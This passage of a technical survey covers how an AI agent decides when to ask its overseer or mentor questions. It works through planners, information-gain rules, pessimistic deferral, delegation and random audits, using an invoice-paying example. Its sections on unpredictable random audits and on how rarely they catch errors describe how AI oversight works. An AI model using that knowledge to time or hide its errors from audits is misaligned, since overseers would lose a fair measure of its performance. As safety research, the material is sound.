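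The difficulty remains even with faster computers, because a request in ordinary language leaves many possible goals and questions to consider. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call exact planning intractable for their assistant and say that existing POMDP solvers cannot handle such open-ended goals and conversations. *MIGU* (2026) simplifies the problem for a robot that either carries out an instruction or asks a yes-or-no question about an object's colour, size, shape or position. It keeps only the most likely interpretations, enough to cover at least 90 percent of the probability, and treats the choice between acting and asking as a one-step POMDP.

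### When the agent has to pay to see its reward

The long-run value of asking is easier to study in a simpler problem called active reinforcement learning. An agent repeatedly chooses actions and always receives the reward, but sees how large it was only if it pays a query cost. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap but having doctors evaluate the result costs £5,000 per patient. An agent that acts and then asks its overseer to grade the work faces the same problem.

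Because the grade comes too late for the present decision, a strict one-step rule would never ask for one, however low the query cost.

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a 2016 workshop, begins with bandits, where the agent faces the same options in every round. The paper argues that the best strategy is to query for a number of rounds and then never again. Suppose that with 30 rounds left, the agent finds that a query is not worth its cost. If it skips the query, it learns nothing, so it enters the next round with the same belief and only 29 rounds left to use an answer. Asking can only have become less valuable, so it will not be worth the cost in any later round either.

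The agent does not fix the length of this opening block of questions in advance, because each answer changes the value of the next one. The argument also assumes that the options and the query cost stay the same, and that the agent learns nothing when it does not ask. Under those assumptions, it is the clearest support for the claim that an agent should ask early.

The exact solution is again practical to compute only for small problems. If each reward is either 0 or 1, the number of possible beliefs grows roughly as n^(2K), where n is the number of rounds and K the number of options. That is about 2.6 million beliefs for two options and 40 rounds, and 10^48 for six options and 10,000 rounds.

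Krueger and colleagues therefore proposed a shortcut called the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent first estimates m, the number of queries in a row that it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best. It then asks only if

c · m < α · (expected loss from committing to the current favourite for all remaining rounds).

α is a setting that controls how readily the agent asks. The estimate of m depends on how often the agent has observed an option and how far behind it is. With nine observations and a gap of 0.3, their formula gives 2 × ((9 + 1) × 0.3)² = 18. At a query cost of 2, changing its mind would cost the agent 36. If committing now would lose an expected 0.01 per round and 10,000 rounds remain, the total expected loss is 100, so with α equal to 1 the agent keeps asking. With 3,000 rounds left, the loss is 30 and it stops.

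The heuristic avoids the usual mistake because it compares the cost of a whole block of queries with everything the block might save. In simulations over 10,000 rounds, it never quite beat the best alternative, but its performance was more consistent when the query cost changed from 2 to 50.

Many tasks include steps that the agent can't avoid. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing how good that position is doesn't help a player. Krueger and colleagues tried methods that estimated the value of knowing each reward separately, multiplied it by the number of episodes left and divided by the query cost. These methods correctly ignored unavoidable steps, but they asked too little in the early episodes, even though they counted the value of information in future episodes. The researchers attribute this to estimates that used a single simulated environment at a time. Even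 valuable information makes no difference in many of the environments an agent might imagine, so a small sample can easily miss its value.

### Why the usual ways of exploring never ask

Optimism and Thompson sampling, two popular methods for ordinary bandits, fail completely when rewards are hidden. An optimistic agent assumes that each uncertain option is as good as it plausibly could be and takes the one that looks best. An agent using Thompson sampling draws one possible world at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were real. In an ordinary bandit, both methods lead the agent to try uncertain options, and it sees the resulting rewards.

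Schulze and Evans point out that neither method ever queries when querying carries a penalty. Once the agent treats a possible world as known, a query can teach it nothing and is a pure loss. In the basic invoice example, a Thompson-sampling agent would 70 percent of the time imagine an overseer who wants the invoice paid, and 30 percent of the time one who wants it held. Either way, it would treat the answer as known and act without asking.

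Simple trial-and-error learners have a similar problem. They compare an action's average result with and without a query, and the result with a query is always worse by exactly the query cost. They therefore learn to stop asking, even when they need many queries to find the best action.

Later work extends the problem to settings where the agent cannot always observe a reward just by accepting a penalty. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) includes one task in which the agent can accept a penalty to see its current reward, and others in which it must first go to a certain place or complete a sequence of actions. It warns that an agent that tries too soon to avoid the penalty for observing will never see the rewards it needs to learn from. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also allows for rewards that the agent may never be able to observe, as would happen with an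 overseer who reviews only some kinds of work.

### A planner that ignored its own answers

Schulze and Evans showed that active reinforcement learning is a belief-state planning problem, which BAMCP, a standard planner for such problems, can in principle solve. BAMCP draws a possible world from the agent's beliefs, simulates a series of actions and answers in it, and repeats this many thousands of times. It records the average results in a tree of possible histories. When a simulation goes beyond the edge of the tree, a simple rule chooses the remaining actions. With unlimited simulations, BAMCP converges on the best plan.

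Schulze and Evans gave BAMCP two options, with success rates of 20 and 80 percent, and subtracted 0.5 from its reward for each query. Over 30 trials, choosing at random earns 15 on average and always choosing the better option earns 24, so a few queries are clearly worthwhile. An ideal planner with the same initial beliefs queries in each of the first few trials, but BAMCP, with 200,000 simulations, almost never queried. With 50 trials, it queried only with low probability.

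The simple rule that finished each simulation was the cause, because it did not use what the simulated agent had just learned. After ten successes in ten tries with one option, the rule was just as likely to choose the other.

A simulation can undervalue asking if the simulated agent ignores the answer. In the invoice example, suppose 20 invoices remain and a perfect answer costs 0.5. If the simulated agent asks and then flips a coin for each invoice, it gets half of them right, the same as without asking, so asking appears to lose 0.5. If it follows the answer instead, it gets all 20 right and ends 5.5 ahead of an agent that always pays.

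BAMCP could not easily escape this error. Its simple rule learned only from real queries, but the planner made real queries only if simulated ones looked worthwhile, and they did not, because the rule had learned nothing. Schulze and Evans call this a vicious circle. They found the same weakness in a task with no query cost, where exploring a long loop is worthwhile only if the agent then goes round it many times. BAMCP did well with loops of four steps but fell rapidly behind on longer ones, and ended up no better than a simple learner.

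Their repaired version, BAMCP++, makes two changes. Inside each simulation, a separate copy of the simple learner trains on the simulated answers and uses them in later simulated rounds. The planner also collects the results of several simulations at the edge of the tree before deciding which branch to explore further, so one unlucky result does not rule out a query too soon.

On the two-option problem with more than 15 trials, BAMCP++ scored close to an agent that always chose the better option but had the penalty for three queries deducted from its score. With 12 trials, it fell short of an ideal planner, which would query. When there are so few trials, the agent has no room for error after a query, so most simulated futures that begin with one end badly. Even after 100,000 simulations of the 15-trial problem, BAMCP++ rated not asking as better.

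Schulze and Evans then compared BAMCP++ with two simpler methods on multi-step problems. One used a version of the mind-changing heuristic, and the other queried every action the first N times the agent took it. In a "late fork" task, only the last step involves a choice, so the agent should query only there. In an "early fork" task, the choice comes first and every later reward matters. The table gives average total reward minus query costs.

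| Task | BAMCP++ | Query the first N times | Mind-changing heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random problems | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late fork, 4 steps, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
| Early fork, 5 steps, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Early fork, 5 steps, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

In the last row, with 50 episodes of five steps, the planner had to look 250 steps ahead with the same number of simulations as before, and a rule that asked about everything a fixed number of times did much better. A long horizon makes early questions more valuable, but it also makes their value harder to estimate by simulation. The simple rule had some advantage because Schulze and Evans had tuned N on problems with similar rewards.

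### The same trap in training

An agent can also learn from experience when to stop asking, and it can then run into much the same problem. Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, trained one neural network to choose experiments and another to estimate the value of continuing. They proved that the best rule is to stop exactly when stopping now is worth at least as much as continuing and making good decisions later.

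Early in training, however, the system chooses its later experiments poorly, so continuing looks worthless and it stops. Because it stops, it never observes what a good later experiment could achieve, and its estimate of the value of continuing stays low.

Cheng and Huan's remedy is to override the stopping rule during training. At first the system almost always has to continue, even when its rule would have it stop. They then gradually phase out the override until the system follows its own rule.

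The difference was clearest when a moving sensor had to find the source of a pollutant with at most four measurements and a penalty of 0.5 for each. The system trained the ordinary way stopped after about 2.4 measurements on average. The one trained with the gradual method stopped after slightly more than three and earned a higher reward. In one example where both started from the same point, the first system scored −0.564 and the second 2.198. When there was no penalty, both systems learned to use all four measurements. With a penalty of 0.8, they stopped after different numbers of measurements but earned about the same reward.

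These rewards measure information gain, so the experiment does not show how much the information would have improved any decision. But it does show that a system can ask too little even if its objective counts every future step. BAMCP undervalued questions because its simulated agent made poor use of the answers, and Cheng and Huan's system undervalued them because it had not yet learned to ask good questions. In both cases, the solution was to let the agent practise using later information before relying on its estimate of that information's value.

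### Approximations that consider several answers

Some methods use less computation by skipping the full plan and checking only whether a group of answers could be worth having. Heckerman and colleagues proposed one for medical diagnosis. The system first ranks the available tests by their individual net value. If no single test has positive net value, it calculates the net value of the first two together, then the first three, and so on. If any of these groups has positive net value, the system runs the top-ranked test and repeats the calculation after seeing the result.

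The number of possible results doubles with each yes-or-no test in the group, so 20 tests have more than a million. Heckerman and colleagues avoid counting them. Each result adds a weight for or against the diagnosis, and the sum of many independent weights roughly follows a bell curve. The average and spread of that curve are enough to estimate how often the total will cross the threshold for a different decision. For 20 answers from the 65 percent overseer, this method gives a 92.9 percent chance of handling an invoice correctly, compared with the exact figure of 92.6 percent.

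The method assumes that the agent will ask every question in the group. In the invoice example, it would count the full cost of two questions, 1.0, although a sensible agent skips the second if the first answer is "pay". An agent using this method would therefore start asking only at 25 invoices, whereas one using the two-question plan would start at 18. The method is still much better than valuing each question separately.

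Kamar and Horvitz (2013), in *Light at the End of the Tunnel*, studied longer sequences using Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classified photographs of galaxies. Galaxies received 44 votes on average and as many as 93. A computer model could predict the final classification with 88 percent accuracy before any votes and 98 percent after many, but no single vote was informative enough to change its prediction. A rule that looked only one vote ahead therefore never asked for any.

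Their method simulates a complete series of votes for a galaxy, then samples a correct classification from the model's probabilities after the last vote. It goes back through the series to check how the system would have done if it had stopped after each vote, so one simulation gives evidence about every possible stopping point. Standard tree-search planners use most of their early simulations on the first few votes, and in this test they often stopped too soon, even with more computing time.

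Kamar and Horvitz tested the method on 1,000 galaxies, with a reward of one dollar for each correct classification. When each vote cost a hundredth of a cent, the method was as accurate as collecting every vote but used only 54 percent of the votes. The method applies to tasks that end with a single decision, so an agent with many invoices would have to replace the value of that decision with the value of all the invoices it affects.

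Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, avoid simulating the sequence at all when they make a choice. They start from the fact that, before costs, the best series of observations must be worth at least as much as one observation and at most as much as perfect information. Both limits are fairly easy to calculate. Their method estimates the long-run value as a weighted mixture:

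w1 · (value of one observation) + w2 · (value of perfect information) + w3 · (value of perfect information about the relevant part) − w4 · (cost of one observation).

The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth, on the query cost, is at least 1 because the agent may need more than one observation. The system learns the weights by trying different combinations in simulation. For the noisy overseer and 18 invoices, one answer is worth 0 and perfect information is worth 5.4. Weights of about 0.14 on perfect information and 1.44 on the query cost would reproduce the two-question plan's net value of 0.018.

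Like Hay and colleagues, Callaway and colleagues wrote about a program's internal calculations. In a task of choosing among two to five options, their method scored 0.6535, which is 99.1 percent of the best possible score of 0.6596. A rule that treated each calculation as if it were the last scored 0.60.

The appropriate weights depended heavily on the cost of each observation. In a simpler task with one yes-or-no prediction, the best fit at a very low cost put most of the weight on perfect information. When each observation cost 0.1 or more, the best fit put all the weight on the value of a single observation. The one-step calculation was then exactly right, because no sensible plan would include more than one observation.

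Tree search over questions has produced mixed results in recommender systems. *Model-Free Preference Elicitation*, a 2024 conference paper by Martin, Boutilier and colleagues, compares ways of choosing up to ten questions to ask a user, such as whether they like science fiction. Its system uses a neural network trained on past conversations to predict both how the user would reply and how good the final recommendation would be.

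With 100 possible yes-or-no questions, looking one question ahead means checking 200 outcomes, looking two ahead means checking 40,000, and looking three ahead means checking 8 million. An exhaustive search beyond one question was feasible only on the smallest dataset, which had 18 film genres. Tree search could look further by sampling and could be faster, but it generally led to worse recommendations than the exhaustive method. A careful one-step calculation may therefore be a better use of limited computing time than a rough plan covering several questions, at least when single answers are informative. The users were simulated. Each conversation ended with one recommendation, so the test does not measure the value of answers for later conversations.

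### When the overseer's reliability is unknown

To make any of these plans, the agent needs to know how often the overseer is right. If the agent is unsure, it can include the overseer's reliability in the hidden state and learn about it from the answers.

Suppose the overseer is equally likely to be careful, and right nine times in ten, or careless, and right half the time. On average this overseer is right seven times in ten, so a single answer about an invoice with a 0.7 probability of "pay" is worth nothing, as before. Two answers are worth 0.068 per invoice, compared with 0.084 for an overseer known to be right seven times in ten. The value is lower because a careless overseer is more likely to be wrong both times, and the agent cannot tell when this has happened.

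The agent now has a reason to ask a question whose answer it already knows. Suppose it has twenty unrelated kinds of invoice, with ten of each, and every question costs 0.5. It first asks a check question. If the overseer answers correctly, which has probability 0.7, the agent's estimate of the overseer's reliability rises to 75.7 percent. One answer about a kind of invoice is then worth 0.57 across the ten invoices of that kind, or 0.07 after the query cost, for a total of 1.43 over the twenty kinds. If the overseer answers incorrectly, the agent asks nothing more. The plan gains 0.7 × 1.43 − 0.5 = 0.5 on average, although the check question does not itself improve any decision.

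A check question is valuable only because it makes later questions worth asking, so a one-step rule would never select it. A rule that multiplies the gain from one answer by the number of later decisions wouldn't select it either, because the check doesn't directly change any of those decisions.

Research on choosing among several overseers has mostly dealt with an easier case. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) describes a problem in which an agent can either choose an option and receive a reward it does not see, or pay one of several teachers to compare two items. The agent knows each teacher's price and how reliably that teacher picks the better item, but not how much each item is worth or how often each option produces it. It can therefore plan when to ask and whom, without having to find out who is reliable. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) selects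 teachers greedily, one query at a time, and chooses the questions at random.

Both papers build on the idea that people make fewer mistakes when the difference between two items is large. An agent that asks the same question many times can therefore estimate roughly how much better one item is from how rarely the teacher picks the other. A teacher who never makes mistakes reveals less, because the agent learns only which item is better, however often it asks. This method works only if the agent knows how reliable the teacher is. Otherwise, frequent mistakes could mean either that the items are nearly equal or that the teacher is careless, and the agent needs a comparison with a known answer to tell which.

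## Asking in order to learn, without computing a value

To plan a sequence of questions, an agent needs to know its future decisions, the query cost and the value of every outcome. With some simpler rules, it needs only the overseer model. It asks when it expects to learn something from the answer, whether or not any decision will change. For several of these rules, there is a proof under strong assumptions that the agent will ask less and less.

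### Uncertainty and information gain

Many of these rules come from active learning, in which a machine learner chooses which examples a person should label. Padmakumar, Stone and Mooney (2018), in *Learning a Policy for Opportunistic Active Learning*, describe two versions. In the usual version, the learner can compare a whole pool of unlabeled examples before it chooses. In sequential active learning, examples arrive one at a time, and the learner has to decide whether to request a label for each without seeing the rest. An agent with a stream of invoices faces the sequential version.

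A common rule is uncertainty sampling, in which the learner asks about the example whose label it is least sure of. On a stream, it can ask whenever its confidence in the likelier answer falls below some threshold, such as 80 percent. Other rules use the expected information gain:

expected information gain = H(b) − Σ p(y | q, b) · H(b_y), summed over y.

H(b), the entropy of the agent's belief, measures its uncertainty in bits. Uncertainty sampling and choosing by expected information gain differ when the overseer is unreliable. If the overseer answers by tossing a coin, the agent stays uncertain and keeps asking under uncertainty sampling, although the expected information gain is zero.

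Both rules can pay for facts that change no decision. Suppose an agent can ask three questions, gets perfect answers, and has a query cost of 0.2:

| Question | Agent's belief | Information gain | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should it pay a petty-cash claim? (A right decision is worth 0.1.) | 50% "pay" | 1 bit | 0.05 |
| Why does the overseer reject duplicate invoices? (The agent will hold them anyway.) | 50% for each of two reasons | 1 bit | 0 |
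| Should it pay a large invoice? (A right decision is worth 10.) | 90% "pay" | 0.47 bits | 1 |

An agent that asks whenever it expects the answer to give at least half a bit of information asks about the petty cash and the duplicates, and loses 0.35 after costs. It pays the large invoice without asking. An agent that follows the one-step rule asks only about the large invoice and gains 0.8.

Information rules do avoid one mistake that comes from valuing answers one at a time. With a low enough threshold, an agent will question the overseer who is right 65 percent of the time, even though a single answer has no value. It will also ask the check question described earlier, which provides about 0.15 bits of information on the overseer's reliability.

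An information rule also limits how many questions the agent can expect to ask. If the agent asks only when it expects to gain at least δ bits, its expected number of questions is at most H(b)/δ, because it can't expect to remove more than its initial uncertainty, H(b). An agent that is 70 percent sure the overseer wants an invoice paid has 0.88 bits of uncertainty, so with a threshold of 0.05 bits it asks fewer than 18 questions on average. Questions tend to come early because each answer leaves less uncertainty to remove. The limit doesn't depend on how many invoices follow, so the rule may ask far too much when the horizon is short.

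### Exploring through a mentor

Theorists have used the same idea to keep agents out of situations they can't recover from. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) gives the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step as long as it chooses action a. If it ever chooses b, it earns nothing from then on. In a second environment, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't safely find out by trial and error, so no algorithm does well in both.

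An overseer who knows which action is safe can prevent this. In this research, the overseer is usually a mentor or advisor who answers by choosing or demonstrating an action. Most of the papers set no query cost and instead prove that the agent asks about a shrinking share of cases.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, design an idealized agent that works in separate episodes. Before each one, it decides at random whether to let a human mentor choose all the actions. The probability is

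p = min(1, η · expected information gain),

where η is a constant that the designers choose. The information gain covers both how the world works and how the mentor behaves. When the agent acts for itself, it maximizes reward in the current episode only, so it has no reason of its own to learn for later episodes. The asking rule makes it learn anyway.

The main result limits the sum of p² over all episodes, and the proof takes four steps:

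1. The agent consults the mentor with probability p, so it expects to gain at least p times the information gain, which is at least p²/η.
2. Over its whole life, it cannot expect to gain more information than the entropy of its initial beliefs.
3. By its own expectations, the sum of p² is therefore at most η times that entropy.
4. The real world may be one that the agent first thought unlikely. To cover this case, the proof divides the limit by the initial probability of the true combination of world and mentor.

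The result requires the agent's prior to have finite entropy and to give the true world and the true mentor nonzero probability. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

A finite sum of p² means, roughly, that p falls faster than one over the square root of the episode number. The agent can still ask infinitely many questions. For example, if p were 1/i in episode i, the sum of p² would be about 1.6, but the agent would keep consulting the mentor occasionally forever. If the sum is at most B, the expected number of mentor episodes among the first N is at most √(N · B).

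B can be very large. If the agent starts with a thousand equally likely models of the world and a thousand of the mentor, and η is 1, B is about 14 million, so the formula rules out constant questioning only after about 14 million episodes. The agent may well ask far less often, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The agent also can't be built as described, because it would have to simulate a vast number of possible worlds.

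*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a 2020 paper on a similar agent, bases the probability of deferring on what the agent would learn from several consecutive steps of mentoring. Either way, the calculation includes facts that don't affect reward, so the agent may ask its mentor questions like the one about duplicate invoices.

### Deferring out of pessimism

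Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, base the decision to ask on reward. Their agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover a fixed share β of the total, such as 95 percent. It then chooses the plan that does best in the worst case among these models. Before each action, it goes through the following steps:

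1. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities.
2. It calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world.
3. It subtracts the reward that its own best plan would earn in the worst case.
4. If the difference is larger than a random positive number, it lets the mentor act. It also defers whenever its own worst-case reward is zero.

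Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the random number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the mentor would earn 0.9 in the sampled world and the agent can count on only 0.4, the agent has a 25 percent chance of deferring. Once experience has ruled out the worst models and the agent can count on 0.8, the chance falls to 5 percent.

The random draw is a form of Thompson sampling, which never asks when each question carries a penalty. The draw works here because deferring carries no penalty and because the agent compares the sampled world with a worst case, so any remaining uncertainty appears as a gap between the two. A gap means that the agent is missing something, but asking now may not supply it, because the mentor's advantage may lie in a situation that arises only much later.

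Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring approaches zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They assume that the true world and the true mentor are among the agent's models, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. They give no convergence rate. They say that nobody has found finite performance bounds for agents in such general environments, and that traps make regret bounds impossible.

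They do prove a safety result that holds from the first step. For any kind of event in a broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. One of the agent's models matches the real world except that reward stops permanently once the event happens. If β is high enough, the agent probably keeps this model in its set as long as the event has never happened. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or leaves the choice to the mentor.

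### Delegating when hypotheses disagree

A simpler test is whether the agent's models agree. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, an online post, describes a system with several predictors of what a human would say. If they all agree, the system uses their prediction, and otherwise it asks the human. Suppose one of N predictors is always right and the human answers correctly. Every question then eliminates at least one wrong predictor, so the system asks at most N − 1 questions in total. But it cannot choose when to ask, and the predictors may disagree when stopping to ask is dangerous.

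Kosoy's agent applies this test to actions that might lead into a trap. Each of its hypotheses describes the environment and the advisor's habits, and the agent permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability becomes very low. At the start of each interval, the agent samples one hypothesis and adopts the policy that would be best if it were true. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current state. If one does, the agent delegates the choice to the advisor.

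The test relies on an advisor who never enters a trap and who takes the best long-run action at least a small share of the time. Suppose the agent has two equally likely hypotheses about invoices without a delivery note. Under the first, paying is best, and the advisor pays 30 percent of them. Under the second, paying leads to a trap, and the advisor never pays. An agent that has sampled the first hypothesis would pay, but it delegates because the second is still possible. If the advisor pays even once, that rules out the second hypothesis. If the advisor holds ten invoices in a row, the probability of the first falls below 3 percent. The agent delegates only where its hypotheses disagree about the advisor, so the advisor's action is always informative.

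Kosoy proves limits on regret and delegation for finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. For a discount factor γ, the effective horizon is M = 1/(1 − γ). Total regret grows at most as M^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows roughly as M^(1/4). When M is 10,000, M^(3/4) is 1,000 and M^(1/4) is 10.

The constants matter a great deal, because the delegation limit includes the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5. Suppose there are ten hypotheses, two actions and an advisor who takes the best action at least a tenth of the time. If the unspecified constant in the theorem were 1, the limit would be uninformative until the effective horizon exceeded about 28 million steps. Unlike a pure imitator, the agent can learn to do better than the advisor, because the advisor only has to take the best action sometimes.

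### Asking about unfamiliar cases

Kosoy's agent can meet the same state many times, but most real agents rarely see exactly the same case twice, so they have to judge which earlier answers apply. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) assume that what is safe in one case is nearly as safe in a similar one. In their model, each decision carries some chance of a catastrophe, and the agent learns only from the mentor's answers. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout minus the agent's.

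They first prove that similarity alone is not enough. Suppose each case is a random number between 0 and 1. An adversary divides this range into 10,000 equal sections and chooses the right action for each one separately. A wrong action adds 0.00005 to the risk of catastrophe in the middle of a section and almost nothing near the edges. Over a million cases, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the right action for at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the others and gets about 450,000 cases wrong. Each mistake adds an average of 0.000025 to the risk, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor would be perfectly safe. In general, if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of cases, the worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value.

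The agent can succeed if it also knows that the mentor follows some policy from a learnable class, such as "pay anything below a certain amount". If the cases are spread out enough, the class must have finite VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity. If an adversary picks each case, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter requirement. For cases described by n numbers, regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) over T cases, while the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

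Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where a mistake can do permanent damage. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and follows a separate path, so an agent that falls into a trap keeps accumulating regret. Their agent asks about a small random share of cases, and also when a case is unfamiliar, meaning that the mentor has not taken the agent's proposed action in any sufficiently similar case the agent asked about before.

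For a million cases, each described by one number between 0 and 1, the agent asks the mentor about a random 3.2 percent to learn which policy the mentor follows. It counts two cases as similar if they are within 0.001 of each other. When the class of policies is as simple as a payment limit, the agent still proposes the wrong action about 330 times, ignoring constants in the proof. The familiarity test keeps each of these mistakes small. If a wrong action in a familiar case adds at most 0.001 to the risk, the mistakes add at most about 0.33 in total, and this total shrinks as the number of cases grows.

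In the full problem with lasting consequences, both regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). This is slower than T, but only slightly when cases have many features. The table shows the share of cases the agent asks about at random, excluding the questions it adds about unfamiliar ones.

| Numbers needed to describe a case | Share asked, 1 million cases | Share asked, 1 billion cases |
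|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 32% | 18% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |

Questions about unfamiliar cases tend to come early, because only about 1,000 points between 0 and 1 can all be more than 0.001 apart. With two possible actions, the agent asks at most about 2,000 such questions, plus one for each time it proposed the wrong action. The roughly 31,600 random questions continue at the same rate from the first case to the last. The theorem shows that an agent with more cases ahead asks about a smaller share of them, not that it asks less as it goes along. An agent that doesn't know how many cases to expect can start with a short horizon and double it each time it runs out. Its rate of random questions then falls with each doubling, by about 16 percent in the one-number case.

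Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how similar two cases are, which nobody knows how to build in general, and it starts with no data. An initial set of examples could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks.

### Random audits

A system can also ask questions only at random. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, proposes a system that consults a human about each decision with a small probability, such as 0.001 percent. It always predicts what the human would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. When it consults the human, the real answer can arrive long after the decision.

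The answer is therefore valuable only because it improves later predictions. This arrangement also lets the human think for hours about a decision that the machine made in seconds, and lets one person oversee thousands of machines.

The system asks questions at a constant rate unless the designers change it. Christiano argues for keeping the rate above zero because humans who are almost never consulted may forget how to do the job, and because the system needs examples of their judgement. A weak predictor needs these examples regularly, while a strong one can infer a lot from other evidence about people.

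Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, also by Christiano, explains that if a human checks cases at random and the system cannot predict which ones, the checked cases do not differ systematically from the others. The system's performance on them is then a fair estimate of its overall performance. Uncertainty sampling gives no such estimate because it selects the hardest cases and never tests the predictions the system is sure of.

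The estimate may take a long time to obtain. If 0.001 percent of decisions are audited, a system has to make about 10 million decisions to receive 100 audits. If 1 percent of its predictions are wrong, there is a 37 percent chance that all 100 audits find nothing. It takes 299 audits without an error to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. At the same audit rate, the system makes 100,000 errors on average before an audit catches one, whether errors are common or rare. An audit every 100,000 decisions may be enough for small payments, but it does not protect against a mistake that does permanent damage the first time.

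Audits can free an agent from the lock-in described earlier, where one answer from an overseer who is right nine times in ten was enough to stop it asking. Over 1,000 invoices, that agent's expected loss from wrong decisions is 100. If it also asks about a random 1 percent of invoices and updates on the answers, the expected loss falls to about 28, for an extra query cost of 3. If it instead keeps asking at the start until one answer has come up two more times than the other, the expected loss falls to about 12, for a query cost of less than 1. When the agent's beliefs are sound, spreading the questions out instead of asking them at the start wastes most of their value.

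The case for random audits is stronger when the agent's beliefs may be unsound. An agent that gives "pay" a probability of 99.9 percent expects only 0.011 bits of information from a perfect answer, and a gain of 0.001 per invoice. If its confidence is mistaken, a rule based on either quantity will keep it from asking and finding out, whereas random audits will still make it ask about some invoices.

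The same consideration applies to an agent with a fixed number of questions. Suppose it has 20 questions for 1,000 invoices. If the invoices are all alike, it should ask as early as possible. But if a new kind of invoice appears halfway through, an agent that asked all its questions early can't ask about it, while one that asks at random still has about ten questions left. Plaut and colleagues' proofs allow for an adversary who chooses the cases as they come, and this is a good reason to keep asking at random throughout.

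### Learning which questions to ask

Padmakumar and colleagues tested whether a system could learn to balance its current task against asking questions that help only with later tasks. In each simulated conversation, a person describes one of four images, and the system has to guess which. Before guessing, it can ask about eight other images, either whether a word such as "yellow" applies to one of them or for the person to point out one that fits the word. The system starts without knowing which images any word applies to, and it keeps what it learns for later conversations.

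Some of the most useful questions are unrelated to the current description. If the person says "a red box", asking whether another object is round cannot help with the current guess, but it may help when someone later describes a round object. Padmakumar and colleagues call such questions opportunistic, and a one-step rule would never ask them. Earlier work they cite found that a system with a fixed policy of asking opportunistic questions identified objects better over time.

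Padmakumar and colleagues used uncertainty sampling to choose which image to ask about for each word, picking the one closest to the boundary between "applies" and "does not apply". Choosing the word was harder, because a rule that favors the words the system knows least spreads questions over so many words that the system learns none of them properly. This is again the problem of increasing returns, so they favored words the system already partly understood and lowered a word's priority once the system knew it well.

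A reinforcement-learning method then trained the system to choose between guessing and asking one of a few candidate questions. A correct guess earned 200 points, a wrong guess lost 100, and each question lost 1. With these scores, a question is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct guess by a third of a percentage point, in the current conversation or a later one.

The trained system guessed correctly more often than a baseline that asked a fixed number of questions before every guess, and it asked fewer questions on average. It also spread its questions more evenly across words. The comparison suggests that a system should adjust how many questions it asks to the situation, but it does not separate the benefit of better timing from the benefit of better questions. The answers came from existing image labels, so the experiment does not show how real people would react to questions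 unrelated to what they had just asked for.

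## When waiting is better than asking early

A query can have high long-run value even when the agent should wait to ask it. The agent needs to know that value to decide whether to ask at all, but to decide when to ask, it must also compare asking now with asking later.

Suppose a company is considering a new supplier whose invoices always lack a delivery note. The company has an even chance of signing the contract. If it signs, ten such invoices will arrive; otherwise none will. Guessing what the overseer wants loses 0.3 per invoice on average. Asking a question loses 0.5 and returns a correct answer that applies to all ten. The table compares three plans against guessing every time.

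| Plan | Gain if ten invoices arrive | Gain if none arrive | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask today | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Ask when the first invoice arrives, and get the answer at once | 2.5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Ask when the first invoice arrives, but get the answer too late for it | 2.2 | 0 | 1.1 |

An agent that asks today wastes the question half the time. If it waits for the first invoice, it avoids that waste and keeps the whole benefit. Even if the reply is slow and the agent has to guess about the first invoice, it still does better than by asking today.

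An agent that follows the one-step rule never asks, even when the first invoice arrives, because 0.3 is less than 0.5. An agent that follows the rule that counts every later decision asks too early here, because that rule compares asking now only with never asking. It asks today and loses 0.25 compared with waiting. In the web-agent benchmark described earlier, the oracle never needed to ask about a reuse-dependent preference before the first task that used it.

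Asking ahead has one advantage when answers are slow, which is that it protects the first decision. Let L be the expected loss from guessing about the first invoice. By asking today, the agent saves L if the invoices arrive and wastes 0.5 if they do not. At even odds, asking ahead therefore wins only if L is above 0.5. More generally, if the invoices arrive with probability p and a question costs c, asking ahead wins when

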